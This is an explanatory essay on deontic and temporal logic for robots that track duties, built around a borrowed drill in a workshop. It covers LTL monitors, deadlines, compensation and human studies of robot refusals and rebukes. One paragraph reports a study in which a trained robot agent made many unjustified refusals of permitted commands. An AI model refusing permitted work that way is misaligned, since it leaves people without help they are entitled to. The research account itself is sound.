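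At least one of Ben's available actions is allowed, and every allowed action must secure what he owes, so he cannot have a duty to secure something that he cannot secure alone. His duty must therefore be something like "Ben brings Ana the drill". A monitor that checks only whether Ana has the drill back would record a violation by Ben even if he brought it and Ana did not open the door.

Rong and Ding proved that a computer can always decide whether a formula of their logic is valid, but not that it can do so quickly. For a closely related logic of action and time, the computation needed to decide whether a formula can be true grows, in the worst case, doubly exponentially with the formula's length. A workshop robot would need a small fragment of the language, or rules compiled in advance.

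### Three claims about one drill

It is easy to confuse the claims that Ben ought to return the drill, that the drill ought to be back with Ana, and that the robot ought to make sure Ben returns it. In each of these cases, exactly one of the three claims is true, so none entails another.

| Case | Ben ought to return it | It ought to be back with Ana | The robot ought to see that Ben returns it |
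|---|---|---|---|
| Ana has a new drill and no room for the old one, which Ben needs. She has not released him from the loan. The robot only sweeps. | True | False | False |
| Dan took the drill home by mistake, and the robot cannot leave the workshop. | False | True | False |
| Ben may keep the drill as long as he likes and is making good use of it. The robot's operator has ordered it to get him to bring the drill back. | False | False | True |

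Someone might object to the top row, arguing that the drill ought to be back with Ana because a world in which people keep their word is better. But that argument derives the value of the outcome from Ben's duty, so a robot that knew only which outcomes were best would not discover the duty from that knowledge.

Rong and Ding considered using a single "ought" with no agent attached. It would be more expressive in one way, because it could express a requirement that several people coordinate, as when two people must lift a bench at the same time. They preferred a separate operator for each agent because legal duties fall on particular agents, often regardless of what others do.

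The claim about the robot has a further problem. Read literally, it would be `O_r[r][b]p`, meaning that the robot r ought to see to it that Ben sees to it that p. If the robot's action guaranteed that Ben's action delivers the drill, Ben would have no choice, because he can combine any of his available actions with the robot's, and all of them would have to deliver it. Acting earlier does not help the robot, since it would have to leave Ben with no alternative later on. These limits follow from the conditions that Rong and Ding place on agents' choices. A duty for the robot should therefore concern something it controls, such as having reminded Ben.

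### The person Ben owes

Ana's claim and Ben's duty form a pair in the scheme of the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld. Rong and Ding write both as `O_b[b]p`, which refers to Ben but not Ana. They acknowledge that `O_ba`, with a second index for the counterparty, would be more faithful to Hohfeld.

They left out the second index because they did not try to answer the question it raises, which is how duties to different people combine into what someone ought to do all things considered. Suppose Ben has promised to bring Ana her drill at noon and to put up Carla's shelf with it at noon. He has a duty to each of them, but the overall `O_b` cannot require him to do both, since no available action would then be allowed. Resolving these conflicts takes an additional rule, such as giving priority to the owner.

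A robot in the workshop can use the second index to identify who should receive the apology, who may excuse the delay, and whom it may tell about the delay. If the record shows only that Ben is in breach, the robot might report him to Carla, who has no claim to the drill.

Hohfeld's scheme also covers Ben's freedom to use the drill during the loan. He has a privilege to use it if he has no duty to refrain, that is, if Ana has no claim that he refrain. This privilege imposes no duties on others. If Dan is using the only power socket, for example, Ben's privilege does not oblige Dan to move.

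### Duties that depend on what someone believes

Suppose the terms of the loan let Ana ask for the drill back immediately, and she does so on day 3, but her message never reaches Ben. To judge him fairly, the robot has to consider what he believed.

*A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (Engesser and Ciabattoni, 2026) lets the condition of a norm mention beliefs ("doxastic" means "concerning belief"). Its example is a self-driving car that should move right to let an ambulance pass, although there may be a cyclist on that side. The norm "Do not move right if you believe there is a cyclist" lets the car move when it has no idea whether one is there, while "Do not move right if you cannot rule out a cyclist" forbids it. Ben's duty to return the drill can also be written either way. A duty to return it if he believes Ana wants it back is light, while a duty to return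 it if he cannot rule that out is much more demanding, because he would have to return it whenever he was unsure.

Their framework gives each norm a weight and selects the decision with the lowest total weight of violations. Suppose that failing to make way has weight 1 and moving right into a cyclist's path has weight 2. The total for moving right is then 0 if the road is clear and 2 if it is not, while the total for staying put is always 1. If the car does not know whether a cyclist is there, it compares the worst cases and stays put. If the road was clear, the car has broken a norm that it could have kept, but it made the best decision its beliefs allowed. Ben is in the same position when Ana's message does not reach him. He has missed the new deadline, and Ana may ask for her drill, but she has little reason to blame him.

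Engesser and Ciabattoni also proved that the two verdicts must agree when, roughly, the norms depend only on what the acting agent believes and those beliefs are true. The agent can then work out from its own beliefs which norms apply, and a standard optimisation program can find the best decision. This is convenient for the acting agent but not for an onlooker. For example, the robot can see the drill on Ben's bench but can only guess whether he read a message. The logic can express such guesses because it allows beliefs about beliefs.

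A duty that depends on an agent's beliefs also gives the agent a reason to stay ignorant. If Ben has to return the drill early only when he believes Ana wants it, he can avoid the duty by leaving his messages unread. The logic cannot express a duty to hold a belief, so a designer would have to add a duty to do something, such as check messages once a day.

The obligation and prohibition operators in this logic have no agent index. "Ben returns the drill" can be obligatory, but the operator doesn't mark the obligation as Ben's. Rong and Ding's logic has the index but doesn't represent beliefs. Representing both Ben's duty and his excuse would require combining the two logics.

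### What the robot can do about Ben

A robot that can represent Ben's duty can use it in planning without saying anything. On day 3, it can predict that the drill will probably be back by the end of day 5, and so leave Ana's shelf until day 6. If Ben is late, the wrong prediction disrupts only the robot's plan.

The robot can also decline to help with a breach. For example, Ben might ask it on day 5 to load the drill into his car for a week at his brother's house. Unlike Baxter's refusal to throw away another user's things, this refusal would be based on Ben's duty to return the drill on time, so the robot would not refuse if Ana had extended the loan.

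A reminder on the last morning is more active but still leaves the return to Ben. Reporting the delay to Ana on day 6 affects his reputation, and sanctioning him, perhaps by refusing to hand him any more tools, limits what he can do. As the robot moves from private planning to punishment, its mistakes increasingly affect Ben rather than its own schedule.

### How people react when a robot objects

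Going along with a request can itself do harm. Jackson and Williams (2019), in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, studied robots that ask for clarification before checking whether a request is acceptable. They showed online participants in the United States a video of a Pepper robot in a laboratory where a computer was running an experiment. The participants then rated how permissible it would be for the robot to knock over a computer, from 1 (completely impermissible) to 7. The average rating was low (95% credible interval 1.8 to 2.6).

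Half of the 58 participants then watched a person ask Pepper to inspect the computer, and the other half watched the person ask it to knock the computer over. In both videos Pepper asked whether the person meant the computer on the left or the one on the right. When the participants repeated their ratings, those who had watched the "knock over" video had shifted towards "permissible" by about one standard deviation more than the others. The data were about 310 times as likely if the videos had different effects as if they had the same effect. There was similarly strong evidence that participants also came to think the robot itself considered the act more permissible.

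Jackson and Williams pointed out that the person's request alone might have caused the shift, because it differed between the videos along with Pepper's reply. A follow-up, *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (2020), tested a system that checks whether the possible meanings of a request are acceptable before it replies. Among 81 US participants, this kind of reply avoided weakening the norm against stealing, and people rated it as more appropriate. That makes the robot's words a likelier cause. Both experiments measured opinions immediately after a short video, so they don't show whether anyone would behave differently a week later. Still, if Ben asks for help taking the drill away and the robot answers "In the boot or on the back seat?", its question may weaken the norm against stealing.

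Robots can also refuse too often. *When Robots Say No* (2025) compared ways of handling unsafe commands over 100 simulated episodes. A robot that always complied had an unsafe rate of 70.2%. A simple rule for refusing risky commands cut this to 25.8%, with 10.6 refusals per episode, 91% of them justified. An agent trained by trial and reward reached 0.5%, but it refused 19.2 times per episode and only 78% of those refusals were justified. It therefore made about four needless refusals per episode, compared with about one under the simple rule. The trained agent also had the highest trust score, but that score was a number inside the simulation. The accompanying study with people included a "constructive refusal", in which the robot proposes a safer alternative. In the workshop, the robot could offer to ask Ana for an extension.

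People who break rules in public sometimes accept correction from a robot. For *Field Trial of a Queue-Managing Security Guard Robot*, Edirisinghe, Satake and colleagues (2024) interviewed three professional guards, modelled a robot on their work and dressed it in a guard's uniform. The robot managed a queue for ten days at a children's amusement event in Japan, directing visitors to the end of the line and admonishing those who misbehaved. Visitors generally complied, and both visitors and staff had a favourable impression overall.

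Earlier studies that Edirisinghe and colleagues review are less encouraging. People complied less with robots that tried to control them than with humans, felt less guilty about cheating in front of a robot than in front of a person, and found a punishing robot less likeable and less safe to be around. In the group's earlier trial of a robot shop assistant, staff and customers it had not admonished liked the design, but the researchers did not get the views of the customers it had admonished. Queues are also an easy case because everyone can see the rule and the breach, and the matter is over in a minute, whereas Ben's lateness depends on an agreement that onlookers did not hear.

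### How strongly to object

A robot that speaks up must also choose its words. Wen and Williams (2022), in *Hidden Complexities in the Computational Modeling of Proportionality*, proposed a deliberately simple formula for the value of a remark about a violation:

U = Σ (|S_a − S_i| − |S_a − S_c|) − Σ (I_i × F)

The sums run over everyone who hears the remark, including the violator. S_a is how serious the violation really is, S_i is how serious listener i thinks it is, and S_c is how serious the remark makes it sound. I_i is how much the violator cares about looking good to listener i, and F is how much the remark threatens the violator's public image. A remark has more value if it corrects listeners' views of how serious the violation is, and less if it exaggerates the violation or embarrasses the violator.

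Suppose Ben is a day late. The delay deserves a 3 out of 10, but he thinks it deserves a 1. A remark that conveys a 3 has F = 1, and Ben's concern for his image is 0.5 when he is alone with the robot, so the remark's value in private is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. If Carla and Dan are listening, already rate the delay at 3, and each add 1 to Ben's embarrassment, the value falls to 2 − 2.5 = −0.5. A private scolding that makes the delay sound like a 7 has a value of 2 − 4 = −2 before subtracting anything for embarrassment.

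The formula can also favor public shaming. If Carla and Dan underestimate the delay as much as Ben does, correcting all three is worth 6 − 2.5 = 3.5, more than a private correction. Wen and Williams suggest that correcting the violator may deserve more weight than correcting bystanders. They also discuss the opposite worry, that the formula counts embarrassment only as a harm. From a Confucian point of view, a rebuke can help someone develop a proper sense of shame, and people harmed by a violation may feel better when they hear it condemned. But Wen and Williams warn that giving these benefits too much weight could produce robots that look for chances to humiliate people.

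Mott (2024), in *Social Robot Interaction Design to Mitigate Risk in Sensitive and Adverse Contexts*, tested robots' replies to unethical commands both in person and online. The cases ranged from tampering with a pay code to a playful prank. Participants tended to prefer replies without indirect politeness, which supports saying "the drill is due back today" rather than hinting. Mott recommends "bounded proportionality": a robot should match its reply to the offence, but only within limits.

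### The case against robots as police

One objection is that a robot lacks the standing to hold people to their duties. Edirisinghe and colleagues conclude from earlier work that people seem unwilling to accept robots as peers with the status to judge them. Participants in Mott's research also disagreed about whether all humans share the responsibility to respond to a violation or whether it belongs to particular roles.

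One answer, as with the guard's uniform, is to give the robot a role that people recognise. When they arrange the loan, Ana and Ben could agree that the robot will remind Ben on day 5 and tell Ana if the drill is late. Ben would then have accepted the reminder in advance. Such an agreement does not settle every question, because what people accept from a machine is not always what designers ought to build. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* also makes this distinction.

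A robot has the weakest standing when it imposes sanctions. The claim to the drill belongs to Ana, and she may prefer to overlook a day's delay because Ben drove her to the airport last month. A robot that punishes him takes that choice away from her. Wen and Williams note that victims do not always want someone else to speak for them, because it can make them look unable to defend themselves.

Mott's participants worried about data privacy and surveillance. Wen and Williams share the concern and add that police or an oppressive state could misuse such tools. A robot could limit the danger by recording only the object, the two parties and the date. That would be enough for reminders, but not for finding out who took the drill from Ben's bench, so the workshop would have to give up some enforcement.

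The robot might also accuse someone falsely. Wen and Williams's formula assumes the violation happened, but it is easy to extend to cases of doubt. If Ben returned the drill on time, the true severity is 0, and the private remark that was worth 1.5 is now worth −3 − 0.5 = −3.5. On those figures, the remark is worth making only if the robot is more than 70% sure that Ben is late.

The robot needs much less certainty to ask Ben "Has the drill gone back to Ana?" than to accuse him of a breach. His answer may tell the robot about an event it missed. If he says that Ana gave him until day 8, the robot can check with her before it records a breach.

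## Representing duties that run over time

A rule that names only an actor, an action and an object cannot describe Ben's duty to return the drill by day 5, because the duty also has a beginning and a deadline. *Deontic Logic* (Broersen, Gabbay and colleagues, 2013) separates the time at which a duty holds from the time it concerns. For example, you can have a duty now to be at the dentist's tomorrow. On day 3, Ben already has a duty to return the drill, but he need not fulfil it until day 5.

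### Writing the rule in temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a logic for statements about sequences of states. Suppose the robot records one state every evening. On each evening, `lent` is true if Ana lent Ben the drill that day, and `returned` is true if he brought it back that day. *Thou Shalt is not You Will* (Governatori, 2014) uses the operators below, then argues against LTL as a language for norms.

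| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `X p` | p is true in the next state ("next") |
| `F p` | p is true now or in some later state ("eventually") |
| `G p` | p is true now and in every later state ("always") |
| `p U q` | q is true now or later, and p is true in every state before that ("until") |
| `p W q` | the same, except that q may never come true if p stays true for ever ("weak until") |

The obvious way to write the return rule is `G(lent → F returned)`, which means that whenever Ana lends the drill, it comes back that evening or a later one.

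No finite record can show that Ben has broken this rule, because even on day 600 he might still return the drill the next day. It also can't show that he has satisfied the rule, which covers future loans too, because he might fail to return one of those. *Norm Specification and Verification in Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2018) describes monitors that give one of three verdicts on a finite record. The record satisfies a norm if every possible continuation does, violates it if none does, and is otherwise inconclusive. For this formula, the verdict would always be inconclusive.

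The rule therefore needs a deadline. A designer could count the evenings:

`G(lent → (returned ∨ X returned ∨ XX returned ∨ XXX returned ∨ XXXX returned))`

For a loan made on day 1, the five terms cover the evenings of days 1 to 5. If none is true, Ben breaks the rule on day 5, and nothing he does later can change that. But the length of the loan is now part of the formula, so Ana would need a new formula to extend the loan.

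Another option is to add a proposition `due`, which is true on the evening when the loan falls due:

`G(lent → (¬due U returned))`

Once Ana has lent the drill, `due` must stay false until the drill is back. A return on day 5, the due date, is on time because `U` restricts only the states before the return. If Ana extends the loan to day 8, the robot marks `due` on day 8 instead and keeps the same formula. The deadline can also be an event without a known date, such as the arrival of Ana's sister.

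### Three kinds of duty

*Tackling Temporal Deontic Challenges with Equilibrium Logic* (Soldà, Cabalar and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes punctual, achievement and maintenance obligations. Someone who borrows a drill may have all three.

| | Punctual | Achievement | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Ben must sign the loan book on the day he borrows the drill. | Ben must return the drill by day 5. | Ben must keep the drill indoors until he returns it. |
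| Begins | When something triggers it | When Ana lends the drill | When Ana lends the drill |
| Ends | At once | When Ben returns the drill | When the period is over |
| Broken | If he does not act at once | If the deadline comes and he has not acted | At the first moment the condition fails |
| In LTL | `G(lent → signed)` | `G(lent → (¬due U returned))` | `G(lent → (indoors W returned))` |

A program that confused the last two kinds would make bad mistakes. If it treated "keep the drill indoors" as an achievement obligation, one evening indoors would be enough to fulfil it. If it treated the return as a maintenance obligation, Ana would need to have the drill every evening, and Ben would be in breach as soon as he borrowed it.

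In *Characterising Deadlines in Temporal Modal Defeasible Logic*, Governatori, Hulstijn and colleagues (2007) write an achievement obligation as three rules, which start it, end it and detect a violation. For the drill, the first rule puts the duty in force from day 1 with no end date. The second ends it on the day after Ben returns the drill. The third reports a violation if the duty is still in force on day 6. If Ben returns the drill on day 4, the duty ends on day 5, and the check on day 6 finds no violation. The rules are defeasible, so other rules can override their conclusions. This lets the program treat an extension as an exception instead of a breach.

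Permissions can also expire. In one of Governatori and colleagues' examples, a bank lets its customers be overdrawn for up to 30 days, after which the usual duty to keep a positive balance resumes. Ben's permission to use the drill expires in the same way. From day 6 the workshop's general ban on using other people's tools applies to him again, so if he drills a hole that morning, he breaks a norm about use as well as the duty to return the drill on time.

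### What happens after the deadline

The formula `¬due U returned` is false once Ben has missed day 5 and stays false whether he returns the drill on day 6 or never returns it. A robot with only this formula would have no reason to expect the drill back.

Governatori and colleagues contrast a late payment, which the customer still has to make, with a wedding cake, which is no use after the wedding. Ben's duty is like the payment, since Ana still wants her drill. If he had also promised to bring the drill to a class that Ana teaches on Saturday, that duty would lapse when the class ended. Whether a duty outlasts its deadline depends on the deadline's purpose and on convention, so the robot cannot work it out from the words "by day 5" alone.

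A duty can also change when its deadline passes. In an example that Alechina, Dastani and Logan discuss, a customer has 7 days to pay an invoice. A customer who misses that deadline has 15 days to pay the amount plus 5% interest, and after that a month to pay the amount plus 10% interest.

Governatori and colleagues combined four two-way distinctions: obligation or permission, achievement or maintenance, with or without an explicit sanction, and persisting or not. They found that 9 of the 16 combinations make sense. For instance, a maintenance obligation cannot persist after its deadline, because it ends then. Other systems treat persistence the same way for every obligation. In the conditional norms that Alechina, Dastani and Logan describe, an obligation lapses as soon as the agent has obeyed or violated it. A designer who used such a norm for the drill would need a second norm to require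 Ben to return it after missing the deadline.

Deadlines that never come raise a similar choice. Suppose Ana asks for the drill back "before I move house" and then never moves. *Meeting the Deadline*, by Dignum, Broersen and colleagues, sets out three views: that such a duty is impossible, that it exists but has no force, or that Ben must still return the drill at some time. The formula with `U` implements the last view, because `U` requires the return to happen. Replacing `U` with `W` would let Ben keep the drill for ever in this case.

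### Carrying a duty from one day to the next

Before the deadline, if Ben does not fulfil his duty on one day, he must still have it the next. Broersen and Brunel (2008), in *What I Fail to Do Today, I Have to Do Tomorrow*, call this the propagation property. A logic can easily lack this property if it defines a duty as whatever happens in the ideal courses of events. Suppose that Ben returns the drill on day 2 in all of these. On day 3 there is nothing left to do in any of them, so the logic would imply that Ben has no duty, even though the drill is still on his bench.

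Broersen and Brunel consider only ideal histories that have the same past as the actual one. On day 3, Ben still has the drill in these histories, so he still has to return it. Once someone has violated a duty that concerns the present moment, the logic drops to a lower level of ideality, roughly the best that can still happen. Soldà and colleagues control propagation more directly, with a template called a repeater that copies an obligation from each state to the next. A designer can also use the repeater to cancel the obligation, for example if Ana lets Ben keep the drill.

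Dignum and colleagues tried to define the whole duty using a marker, `Viol(a)`, which is true whenever agent a is in violation. In their simpler definition, Ben has a duty to return the drill by day 5 if `Viol(Ben)` is true at the deadline in every possible future in which he has not returned it by then.

As they point out, this definition oddly gives agents a duty to do anything they are certain to do before the deadline. Suppose Dan is so fond of sweeping that he sweeps the workshop before Friday in every possible future. No future contains a missed deadline, so the condition holds trivially and Dan has a duty to sweep. Their more complex definition requires the deadline to arrive and allows a violation only if the agent misses it. This narrows the problem, but Dan still acquires the duty if Friday is certain to come, he is certain to sweep before then, and he never violates anything.

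The complex definition also makes each verdict permanent. If Ben returns the drill on time, `Viol(Ben)` must be false from then on, and if he misses the deadline for a saw, it must be true from then on. The definition therefore produces a contradiction if he does both, though people often keep one promise and break another. Dignum and colleagues wanted to tie each violation to a particular duty, as a landlord does with each month's rent. Giving every duty its own serial number would do this, but the numbers would not show when two duties conflict, such as a duty to pay a conference fee and a later order not to pay for any conference. They suggested labelling each violation with the details of the duty instead, for example something like `Viol(Ben, drill, day 5)` in the workshop.

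### A monitor for the drill

The robot can track one loan with a finite automaton, which is always in one of a fixed number of states and moves between them according to what it observes. Six states are enough. When Ana lends the drill on day 1, the automaton moves from "no loan" to "4 days left", and the robot updates it every evening after that.

| State | If Ben has returned the drill | If he still has it |
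|---|---|---|
| 4 days left | No loan | 3 days left |
| 3 days left | No loan | 2 days left |
| 2 days left | No loan | 1 day left |
| 1 day left | No loan | Overdue |
| Overdue | No loan | Overdue |

The monitor is in the state "2 days left" on the evening of day 3, and it moves to "overdue" on the evening of day 5 if Ben has not returned the drill. With the drill on Ben's bench on the evening of day 6, the monitor is in the state "overdue" if he never returned it, or "4 days left" if he returned it on time and borrowed it again that morning.

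The monitor uses only returns and dates. If Ben is on a train five hours away at eleven at night on day 5, the monitor still shows one day left. Dignum and colleagues note that a model with continuous time could detect a violation before the deadline, once the agent can no longer act in time. The robot would then need information about trains as well as loans.

The monitor's six states leave out two things that matter to Ana. When Ben returns the drill on day 7, the monitor goes back to "no loan" and no longer records that he was late. If he owes her a repair for being late, the robot needs a separate record or a seventh state. The monitor also can't represent some extensions. If, on the evening of day 3, Ana moves the deadline to day 8, five days remain, and the monitor has no state for that. The designer can add states up to a maximum loan length, or store the due date as a number and compare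 it with the calendar.

Alechina, Dastani and Logan write a similar test as a formula about the past. Ben violates the norm in a state if the deadline has arrived, the drill is not back, and no return or earlier deadline has occurred since the loan began. Because the formula does not refer to the future, the robot can evaluate it from its record on the evening of day 5.

The amount of computation needed for monitoring depends on how much the robot has to consider at once. Five tools with six states each have 6^5 = 7,776 combinations if borrowers are not distinguished. With a dozen possible borrowers, each tool has 61 states, one for "no loan" and five for each borrower, so five tools have 61^5 combinations, or about 845 million. Longer loans also add states. With a single borrower and 30 days to count down, each tool needs 32 states, which gives about 34 million combinations for five tools.

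A robot that only has to track which tools are overdue can avoid these numbers by running five small monitors side by side and storing the current state of each. The joint total matters when a program must choose an action for every combination, as it may when a designer joins the monitors to a decision process. A single monitor can also be large if it is built automatically. According to Alechina, Dastani and Logan, the standard method for turning an LTL formula into a three-verdict monitor can produce one whose size is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. The drill's monitor is far from this worst case, since it grows by only one state for each extra day.

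### When Ben is late

Suppose Ben returns the drill late, on day 7, and therefore has a contrary-to-duty obligation to give Ana a new drill bit. In *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, Governatori distinguishes contrary-to-duty obligations as they are usually written from a narrower kind called compensatory obligations.

The usual pattern for a compensatory obligation is "p is obligatory; if p is false, q is obligatory." For the drill, this becomes "The drill must be back on day 5; if it is not back on day 5, Ben owes a new bit." The second part depends only on where the drill is. If Ana has extended the loan to day 8 and Ben still has the drill on day 5, he would owe her a bit for doing what she allowed. A compensatory obligation requires a violation, so Ben owes a bit only if he had to return the drill on day 5 and failed to.

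Compensation also changes the final verdict. If Ben gives Ana the new bit, the outcome is still acceptable, though not as good as a return on time. Governatori allows that some duties triggered by a violation do not compensate for it. For instance, Ben may have a duty to tell Ana that the drill will be late. Telling her helps her plan but does not make up for the delay.

Bringing a new bit compensates for Ben's failure to return the drill on day 5, and should not be represented as an exception that permits him to return it late. Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023), in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, explain the difference with a standard puzzle about a holiday cottage. The cottage must not have a fence; if it has one, the fence must be white; and if the cottage is by the sea, it may have a fence. The rule about the sea is an exception, so an owner who relies on it has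 done nothing wrong. The rule about white paint applies to an owner who has already broken the rule against fences, and the fence remains undesirable after it is painted. If the robot encoded the new bit as an exception, it would conclude that Ben may return the drill late as long as he brings a new bit.

Standard deontic logic also fails on the puzzle. In this early system, a duty to do something implies a duty to do whatever follows from it. A white fence is a fence, so a duty to have a white fence implies a duty to have a fence, which contradicts the ban. The drill example does not have this problem because its two duties concern different times. By day 6 it is too late to return the drill on day 5, but Ben can still bring a bit.

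Time does not always separate the duties. In the Gentle Murder paradox, nobody may kill, but anyone who kills must kill gently. Killing gently is killing, so the killer has both a duty to kill and a duty not to. Soldà and colleagues let a program contain such a pair only if the agent has already violated one of the two duties. Otherwise, the pair is inconsistent in their logic.

The duty to repair needs a deadline for the same reason as the duty to return. "If Ben is late, he eventually brings a new bit" sets no deadline, so Ben can never be shown to have broken it. Governatori and colleagues note that giving each sanction a deadline can lead to a cascade of duties, and the designer has to decide where it ends.

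A designer also has to test duties that a well-behaved system would rarely encounter. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) gives the example of an agent that must keep a medicine cabinet full and, if it is not full, must place an order next. To test such a duty, the researchers forced their agent into a state that violated the first duty and then checked whether the second held. A tester could do the same for a workshop robot by starting a simulation on day 6 with the drill still on Ben's bench.

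### The dispute over LTL

Governatori's argument against LTL uses a fictional Privacy Act, modelled on Australian law. An organisation may not collect personal information without a court order. If it does, it can excuse the collection by destroying the information before accessing it. It also may not collect medical information unless it is permitted to collect personal information. The Act treats personal and medical information as separate.

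A workshop could have rules with the same structure. Carla may not use Ana's drill without permission, but if she does, she can make up for it by cleaning and recharging the drill. She may not use Ana's drill bits unless she is permitted to use the drill.

The Act should lead to these verdicts:

| Court order | What the organisation does | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Collects either kind of information, or neither | Compliant |
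| No | Collects neither kind | Compliant |
| No | Collects only personal information, then destroys it unread | Weakly compliant |
| No | Collects personal information and does not destroy it | Violation |
| No | Collects medical information | Violation, whatever else it does |

Suppose that an organisation without a court order collects both personal and medical information on Monday and destroys the personal information unread on Tuesday. The destruction excuses the collection of personal information. But the organisation never had permission for that collection, so it had no permission to collect medical information either. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including high court judges and law professors, and all agreed that collecting the medical information was illegal.

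To write the Act in LTL, let C mean that there is a court order, A that the organisation collects personal information, B that it destroys this information, and D that it collects medical information. Governatori used `G` for prohibitions and `F` for permissions. The choice has a rationale. Deontic logic usually treats an act as permitted if there is no obligation to refrain from it, and `F` is related to `G` in the same way, since p happens at some time exactly when it is not always false. Governatori also defined an operator for compensation. The formula `p ⊗ q` is true if p is always true, or if p is false at some time and q is true then or later. The Act then becomes four formulas:

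- N1: `¬C → (¬A ⊗ B)`
- N2: `C → F A`
- N3: `G ¬A → G ¬D`
- N4: `F A → F D`

The organisation's conduct satisfies all four formulas. N1 is true because the destruction on Tuesday follows the collection on Monday. N2 is true because there is no court order. N3 applies only to organisations that never collect personal information, and this one did. N4 is true because the organisation collected both kinds of information. The conduct therefore complies with the formulas, although the lawyers considered it illegal.

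Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, replied that the translation is at fault. N2 was supposed to mean that an organisation with a court order may collect personal information, but it means that the organisation will collect it. An organisation that obtained an order but chose not to use it would therefore break N2. N4 has the same defect. N3 was supposed to link two prohibitions, but it links two facts about what happens, and it stops applying as soon as someone breaks the first prohibition.

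They then classified the possible sequences of events in ordinary LTL:

- Fully compliant: `G(C ∨ (¬A ∧ ¬D))`
- Weakly compliant: `F(¬C ∧ A) ∧ G((¬C ∧ A) → F B) ∧ G(¬C → ¬D)`
- Violating: `F(¬C ∧ (D ∨ (A ∧ ¬F B)))`

Every sequence satisfies exactly one of these formulas. The disputed case is a violation, because on Monday the organisation collects medical information without a court order, and nothing it does on Tuesday affects that part of the formula.

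Special propositions that mark violations strengthen the reply. The technique comes from earlier logicians who read "p is obligatory" as "if p is false, there is a violation." In an example from Alechina, Dastani and Logan's 2018 survey, a late library book produces the marker `viol1`, which leads to a fine. A designer could give the Privacy Act one marker for `A ∧ ¬C` and another for `D ∧ ¬C`, and let destroying the personal information redeem only the first. The designer then doesn't need to express permission as a prediction, because an act is permitted, at least in the weak sense, if it would not produce a marker.

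This answers the general claim that LTL cannot express norms, and Governatori had already conceded that the paradox defeats only one formalisation. Governatori's remaining objection was that one could derive formulas from a list of lawful sequences, but people would first have to do the legal reasoning themselves, and the resulting check would be uninformative because every listed sequence would pass. The objection that the check is uninformative does not apply to Alechina and colleagues' formulas, which were written from the rules and can classify the conduct of an organisation that nobody had in mind when writing them.

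The first half is stronger. The Act makes medical collection depend on whether personal collection is permitted, but the formulas make it depend directly on the court order, because a person worked out the link between the two permissions and then left it out. If parliament later allowed organisations to collect personal information with the subject's consent, someone would have to find and change every formula that mentions C, including the parts about medical information. A system that stored the original rule, "if A is permitted, so is D", would need only the new permission. Ana's workshop changes its permissions far more often than a parliament does, so this problem matters more for the robot than the paradox does.

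The formulas for weak compliance have two smaller gaps. They set no deadline for destruction, as Alechina and colleagues acknowledge, so a monitor could never establish that an organisation had failed to destroy what it collected. They also do not match each destruction to a specific collection. An organisation that illegally collected two files and later destroyed one would count as weakly compliant, just as one new drill bit would make up for all of Ben's late returns. Labelling each violation with its details, as Dignum and colleagues suggested, would close the second gap.

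Governatori showed that the paradox also arises in standard deontic logic, so changing to another logic does not always remove it. He traced the paradox to the way compensation works, because an outcome with a compensated violation still counts as legal. If a program treats an act as permitted whenever it occurs in at least one legal outcome, it will conclude that the violation was permitted. A robot that classed "two days late, with a new bit" as acceptable could therefore infer that Ben was allowed to be late.

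As a compromise, Soldà and colleagues write norms in a richer language and translate them into LTL for computation. Their language can express strong and weak permission, and it lets later information cancel a duty. Checking whether a set of rules in the full language is consistent can require memory that grows exponentially with the size of the rules. They also found a smaller fragment that a program can translate into LTL without a large increase in size, and that is still rich enough for planning problems with duties and deadlines. So far they have applied the system only to a single agent, so it does not yet separate Ben's duties from the robot's.

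## A full formal account of lending and returning

A loan gives someone a duty that lasts for days, and people can change who has the duty or how long it lasts while the drill is out. Ana can extend the loan or ask for the drill early. Ben can break the drill, lose it or pass it to Dan. A robot that tracks the loan has to record who gains or loses a duty each time.

### The life of the loan

Suppose Ana and Ben have agreed that she may extend the loan or recall the drill at a day's notice, and that he pays for any damage he causes. They have not discussed whether he may lend it to someone else. In the table, days 1 to 4 form one story, and the remaining rows are different ways it could continue.

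| Event | What begins | What ends |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1: Ana lends Ben the drill until day 5 | Ben may use it and must return it to Ana by day 5. Ana must leave it with him. | The ban on Ben using it |
| Day 2: Ben uses it | Nothing | Nothing |
| Day 3: Ana extends the loan | Ben must return it by day 8, and may use it until then. | The day 5 deadline |
| Day 4: Ana recalls it | Ben must return it by day 5. | The day 8 deadline |
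| Ben lends it to Dan without asking | Dan must hand it over if Ana asks. Ben must answer to Ana for passing it on. | Nothing |
| Ben damages it | Ben must tell Ana and pay for the repair. | Nothing |
| Ben loses it | Ben must tell Ana, and may have to replace it. | Perhaps the duty to return it |
| Ben returns it | The ban on Ben using it applies again. | Ben's permission and his duty to return it |

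Ordinary use of the drill doesn't change anyone's duties, so the robot can ignore most of what Ben does with it. But if Ben cracked the casing on day 2, his duty to pay for the repair continues after he returns the drill.

When Ben lends the drill on to Dan, he gives Dan possession of it, but only Ana can make Dan's use of it permissible. Dan has an excuse if he reasonably thought the drill was Ben's. Either way, Ben still owes Ana the drill.

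Loss is the hardest row to fill in. Ben cannot return a lost drill, but Ana is still without one. Whether he must replace it may depend on whether he left it on a park bench or a burglar took it from his locked shed. The robot would have to find out how the drill disappeared, or Ana and Ben would have to agree in advance that the borrower bears every risk.

### What it takes to have a power

Most changes in the first half of the table happen because Ana has the normative power to make them. Such a power is different from permission to use it, as Ana's promise to her sister shows. Farrell, Sergot and colleagues distinguish both from practical ability in *Using the Event Calculus for Tracking the Normative State of Contracts*. If Ana wants to extend the loan while her phone is dead, she has the power and permission to do so but temporarily lacks the ability.

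Farrell and colleagues also use the philosopher John Searle's distinction between brute and institutional facts. It is a brute fact that Ben is holding the drill, and an institutional fact that he has borrowed it. On this account, someone has a power when a group counts an ordinary act of theirs as creating an institutional fact. Handing a drill across a bench can count as lending, giving, selling or returning it. To formalise lending, a designer therefore needs a rule such as "if an owner hands over a tool after agreeing on a date, that counts as lending it until that date." If Carla handed over Ana's drill, that would not count as lending it, because Carla is not the owner.

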